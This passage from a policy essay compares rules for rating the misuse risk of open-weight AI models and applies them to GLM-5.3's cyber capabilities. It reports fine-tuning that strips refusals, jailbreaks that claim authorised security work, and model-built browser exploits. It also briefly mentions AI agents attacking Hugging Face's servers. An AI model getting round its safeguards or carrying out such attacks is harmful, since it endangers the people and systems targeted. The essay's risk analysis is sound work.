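Every release passes, and the fifth reaches the limit. More generally, if the starting level is B, the limit is L, and each release adds d points, with d within the allowance, the limit is reached after (L − B)/d releases. The allowance affects only how many releases it takes. A single developer could divide a 20-point improvement into five versions and publish them over a few months.

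Supporters of the marginal rule can reasonably reply that blocking the fifth release would have a benefit of only 4 points, because a model that scores 56 would still be public. No single developer caused the other 16 points, and it seems unfair to rate the last developer as if it had. On this view, the accumulated risk is a problem for governments, or for developers acting together, and rating one release can't solve it.

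They can also question whether the limit stays at 60. Kapoor and colleagues include defences in their method, and people who protect computer networks can use each new model too. If every release helped these defenders enough to raise the limit by 4 points, it would be 80 by the time the best model reached 60, and the margin would still be 20 points.

This reply is plausible for software that companies update quickly. It is much weaker for old hospital equipment, and weaker still for biology, because the human body can't be patched like software. Defenders also need time to turn a model's help into better defences. AISI treats the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, and its latest estimate for cybersecurity is only a few months.

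One remedy is to freeze the baseline. If raters always compared new models with the original score of 40, the release at 44 would pass and the one at 48 would fail. OpenAI's biology threshold works somewhat like this, because it measures help against the tools available in 2021. But a frozen baseline of 40 with an allowance of 5 is an absolute limit of 45, so it loses the marginal rule's main advantage.

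Using both tests would be better. A rater could ask how much each release adds and whether it would bring the total to 60. The marginal test would catch sudden jumps, and the absolute limit would catch gradual increases. A difficult case remains when one developer recklessly publishes a model at 70 and another wants to publish one at 65. The second release adds little to what attackers can do, which is why OpenAI wanted an exception. Even then, the rating should show that the second model is dangerous, and any leniency should be left to the decision about whether to release it.

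### Credit for stopping casual misuse

Under the actor rule, an evaluator rates the risk from each kind of user separately and then combines the ratings. The best argument for this rule is that risk depends on who tries to misuse a model, and refusals work against people who give up easily. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and Tse and colleagues' four groups of potential attackers could serve as the categories of user.

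The residual-risk formula can include this. For each group i, let N be the number of people who try to cause harm and H the harm that a successful attempt would do. The expected harm is then

Σ NᵢHᵢCᵢ(1 − sᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

In the earlier example of 100 people who want help with something violent, refusals cut the number who got decisive help from 60 to about 7. That calculation counted everyone equally. Suppose instead that each success by one of the 95 casual people does one unit of harm, and each success by one of the five determined people does 100. Refusals then reduce the expected harm from 357 units to about 275, a drop of only 23%, even though they prevent 89% of the successes.

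Both figures are legitimate, and a rater should choose between them based on the question the rating needs to answer. A framework for severe harm should use something like the second, while a school that wants to know whether pupils could misuse a model would care more about the first.

The objection to the actor rule is that casual users can download models that experts have modified, so the groups don't stay separate. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The rule also requires numbers that nobody has, such as the share of attackers who would give up after a refusal, so a developer could easily choose optimistic estimates.

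If capability alone sets the risk level, a developer can't lower a model's risk rating by training it to refuse harmful requests, even though those refusals might stop thousands of impulsive users. Raters could avoid this by rating casual and severe misuse separately and counting refusals only in the rating for casual misuse.

### Credit only for protections that last

The durability rule lowers an open model's rating only for safeguards that have survived a serious attempt to remove them. This gives developers a reason to invest in protections such as data filtering and stops them from claiming credit for a high refusal rate. Tse and colleagues support a version of this rule.

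If evaluators had perfect tests, this rule would give the same result as the capability rule, because a protection that survives malicious fine-tuning already lowers the score measured afterward. When the tests are imperfect, the rules differ in who has to provide the evidence.

Suppose an unprotected version of a model would score 70 for dangerous capability, and the protected version scores 45. A strong attacker could raise the protected version to 55. An evaluator who applies the capability rule but can't afford a strong attack may find only 45 and use that. Under the durability rule, the rater starts from 70 and comes down to 55 only after the developer has shown that the protection holds there. A developer that ran no tampering tests would keep the 70. (These numbers are invented too.)

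This means the developer, rather than the public, bears the consequences of careless testing, but it may be unfair to small companies that can't afford a large experiment. The rater also needs to know how the unprotected version would have performed. Moonshot trained a comparison model for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but many developers won't want to pay for one. And since researchers have no standard tampering test, two raters could reasonably disagree about whether a protection should receive its 15 points.

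### GLM-5.3 under the four rules

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would release the weights after two more weeks of safety work with selected security partners. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after the release. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze.

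Z.ai has published little about what it strengthened. The *GLM-5.3* model card describes benchmark tests in detail, including the company's steps to prevent cheating, but gives no results for refusals, jailbreaks or tampering. It says cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company hadn't intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

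#### What independent testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The comparison included some American models available only to vetted users.

Anthropic's tests, published twelve days later, had broadly similar results. GLM-5.3 produced complete Chrome exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a private 100-task Anthropic test of whether a model can take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware.

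Anthropic also had researchers use the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public into a working exploit. This took eight hours, including 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

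In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra, although the two sets of scenarios weren't identical. GLM-5.3 is therefore dangerous in some respects but not close to the best closed models on long attacks.

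#### How it would be rated

Under the capability rule, GLM-5.3 probably reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, because the browser attack closely resembles the automated discovery and exploitation that OpenAI had in mind. Researchers still had to choose the target and supervise the work, so a rater could argue that the automation was incomplete. Anthropic may have been biased, since it competes with Z.ai and was considering a stock market listing at the time, but CAISI's findings and Z.ai's own scores support the same conclusion.

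Removing the refusals doesn't appear to make the model much less capable. Kumari reports that on two of three sets of harmful requests, Anthropic's modified version refused about 3% and 2% of the time, down from above 90%, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly similar. This evidence is useful because the model has 753 billion parameters, and earlier studies had mostly modified much smaller ones. Some loss of hacking skill is still possible, since a science test doesn't measure the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities.

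The marginal rule also gives GLM-5.3 a high rating if the baseline is what attackers could already download. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A rule that let each release add at most 10 points would have allowed Kimi K3, which scored 7.8 points above GLM-5.2, but blocked GLM-5.3, which scored 22.2 points above Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's gain looks close to zero when measured against Mythos Preview, but attackers couldn't use that model.

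GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in Anthropic's tests that achieved arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 had never done in the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that alarm about open models might exceed the threat, based on Kimi K3's results. That was a fair point about Kimi K3, but it doesn't apply to GLM-5.3. Attackers had started using open tools before the weights came out, though. In the week of the announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

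Under the actor rule, GLM-5.3's refusals count slightly in its favour. In Anthropic's tests, the published version refused a direct malicious request but usually agreed when the person claimed to be doing authorised security work. It also refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, although Irregular used the official version. Its refusals therefore protect mainly against people who state a bad purpose and give up when refused.

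Another argument for a lower rating, from Tom's Hardware, is that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That would exclude many individuals. However, by 2 September other developers had published compressed versions that noze considers within reach of a laboratory's hardware. People had also downloaded the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash about 441,000 times by then, nearly five times as often as the full model. Flash has 321 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the full model but still far too many for an ordinary laptop.

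Under the durability rule, GLM-5.3 gets no credit for its safeguards. Z.ai hasn't published evidence that any of them survive tampering, and Anthropic removed most of the model's refusals. Several developers released modified versions within days of the launch. The 11-day delay may have improved the refusals or helped Z.ai's partners fix flaws in their software, but neither would make the downloaded model harder to modify.

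So three of the rules give GLM-5.3 a high cyber rating, and the actor rule lowers it only for people unlikely to cause severe harm. The choice between rules would matter more for a model that closely matched one already available for download.

### From the rating to the decision

A risk rating estimates danger. Whether Z.ai should have published the weights also depends on the benefits and the alternatives, so a high rating doesn't settle that question. It is better to keep the rating separate from the decision to publish. If a developer lowers a rating because the model will help hospitals find security flaws, nobody can tell from the rating how dangerous the model is or whether the benefits justify the danger.

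In a July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights, companies focused mostly on benefits, arguing that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". These claims don't contradict a High rating. Someone could accept both and think that a particular model is too dangerous to publish, or that its benefits outweigh the risk.

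Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. It wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. The company claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. GLM-5.3 also has benefits outside security. KrASIA reported that it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a third-party benchmark of difficult software projects.

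The best-known example of an open model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its servers when closed models declined to help. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open model. It is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 was sufficient for the investigation despite scoring less than half as high on ExploitBench.

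Dario Amodei replied within days to only one of the letter's claims, saying that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Open weights let outside researchers study and test safeguards, but they also let attackers practise removing them in private. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether researchers can turn what they learn into lasting protections, and so far they have had limited success.

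In a post on 17 August that linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His claim is about marginal risk, and the later tests give it some support. It is also about speed, which fits the argument that defenders need time. OpenAI sells access to closed models, but its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so keeping a model closed doesn't remove every danger.

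Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. They point to Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This suggests that much of the defensive benefit doesn't require public weights.

The disagreement, then, is largely about the defenders these programmes leave out. A bank or a large software company can probably get vetted access to a closed model. A small charity, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, may not know the programme exists or may not qualify. Public weights help these people without anyone's permission, but only if they have the hardware and skill to use them. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects could help some of them without the weights being published.

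A developer has a reason to wait when the rating is uncertain, because it can publish the weights later if defenders turn out to need them but can't take them back if attackers benefit more. Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start of more than four months over people who could only use GLM-5.3. Another 11 days added little to that, but several more months might have given more defenders time to find and fix flaws.

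Z.ai put one condition in the GLM-5.3 licence. A company that hosts the model for others and has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. This might improve the safeguards at a few large hosts, but it wouldn't cover a criminal group running a private copy, which would presumably ignore the licence anyway. GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence without this condition.

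#### The argument that someone else will release it

Developers may also argue that restraint is pointless because a competitor will carry on. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it withdrew its promise to pause training. By this marginal reasoning, stopping achieves less if a rival will soon create the same danger anyway, and the careful developer loses its influence.

Every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none will hold back a release. The prediction about rivals may also be partly self-fulfilling, since a company that expects others to release is more likely to release first. OpenAI's clause partly avoids these problems by requiring proof that a rival has already acted.

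The argument is also much stronger for training a model than for publishing its weights. A careful company that keeps training can stay at the frontier, study the risks and sell a protected service. If it publishes the weights, less careful developers can use them as a starting point for their own models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base, which shows how much developers can add to an existing model.

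### What public rules measure

Governments have to choose between the same rules. The NTIA's 2024 report used marginal risk and found too little evidence at the time to restrict open weights. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which is closer to the capability rule. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, which is an advantage given what Irregular found. But outsiders can't check whether evaluators remove an open model's refusals or fine-tune it before testing. If they do neither, the benchmark could badly underrate the model. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios.

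The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several of the rules. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should define levels of risk in terms of capability, though they may add other measures. Their safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and they must take account of how they will release the model. For an open model, these requirements are very close to the durability rule, because a developer that relied on refusals would have to explain why they were adequate when anyone could remove them with further training.

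The Code applies marginal reasoning to the security of weights. A developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and the commitment ends when the developer publishes its own weights. The exemption makes sense for a single model, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But each more capable open release raises the baseline, so the exemption covers more of the closed models. In the invented example, a developer whose model scored 50 would have to protect it after the second release, when the best open model scored 48, but not after the third, when the best scored 52.
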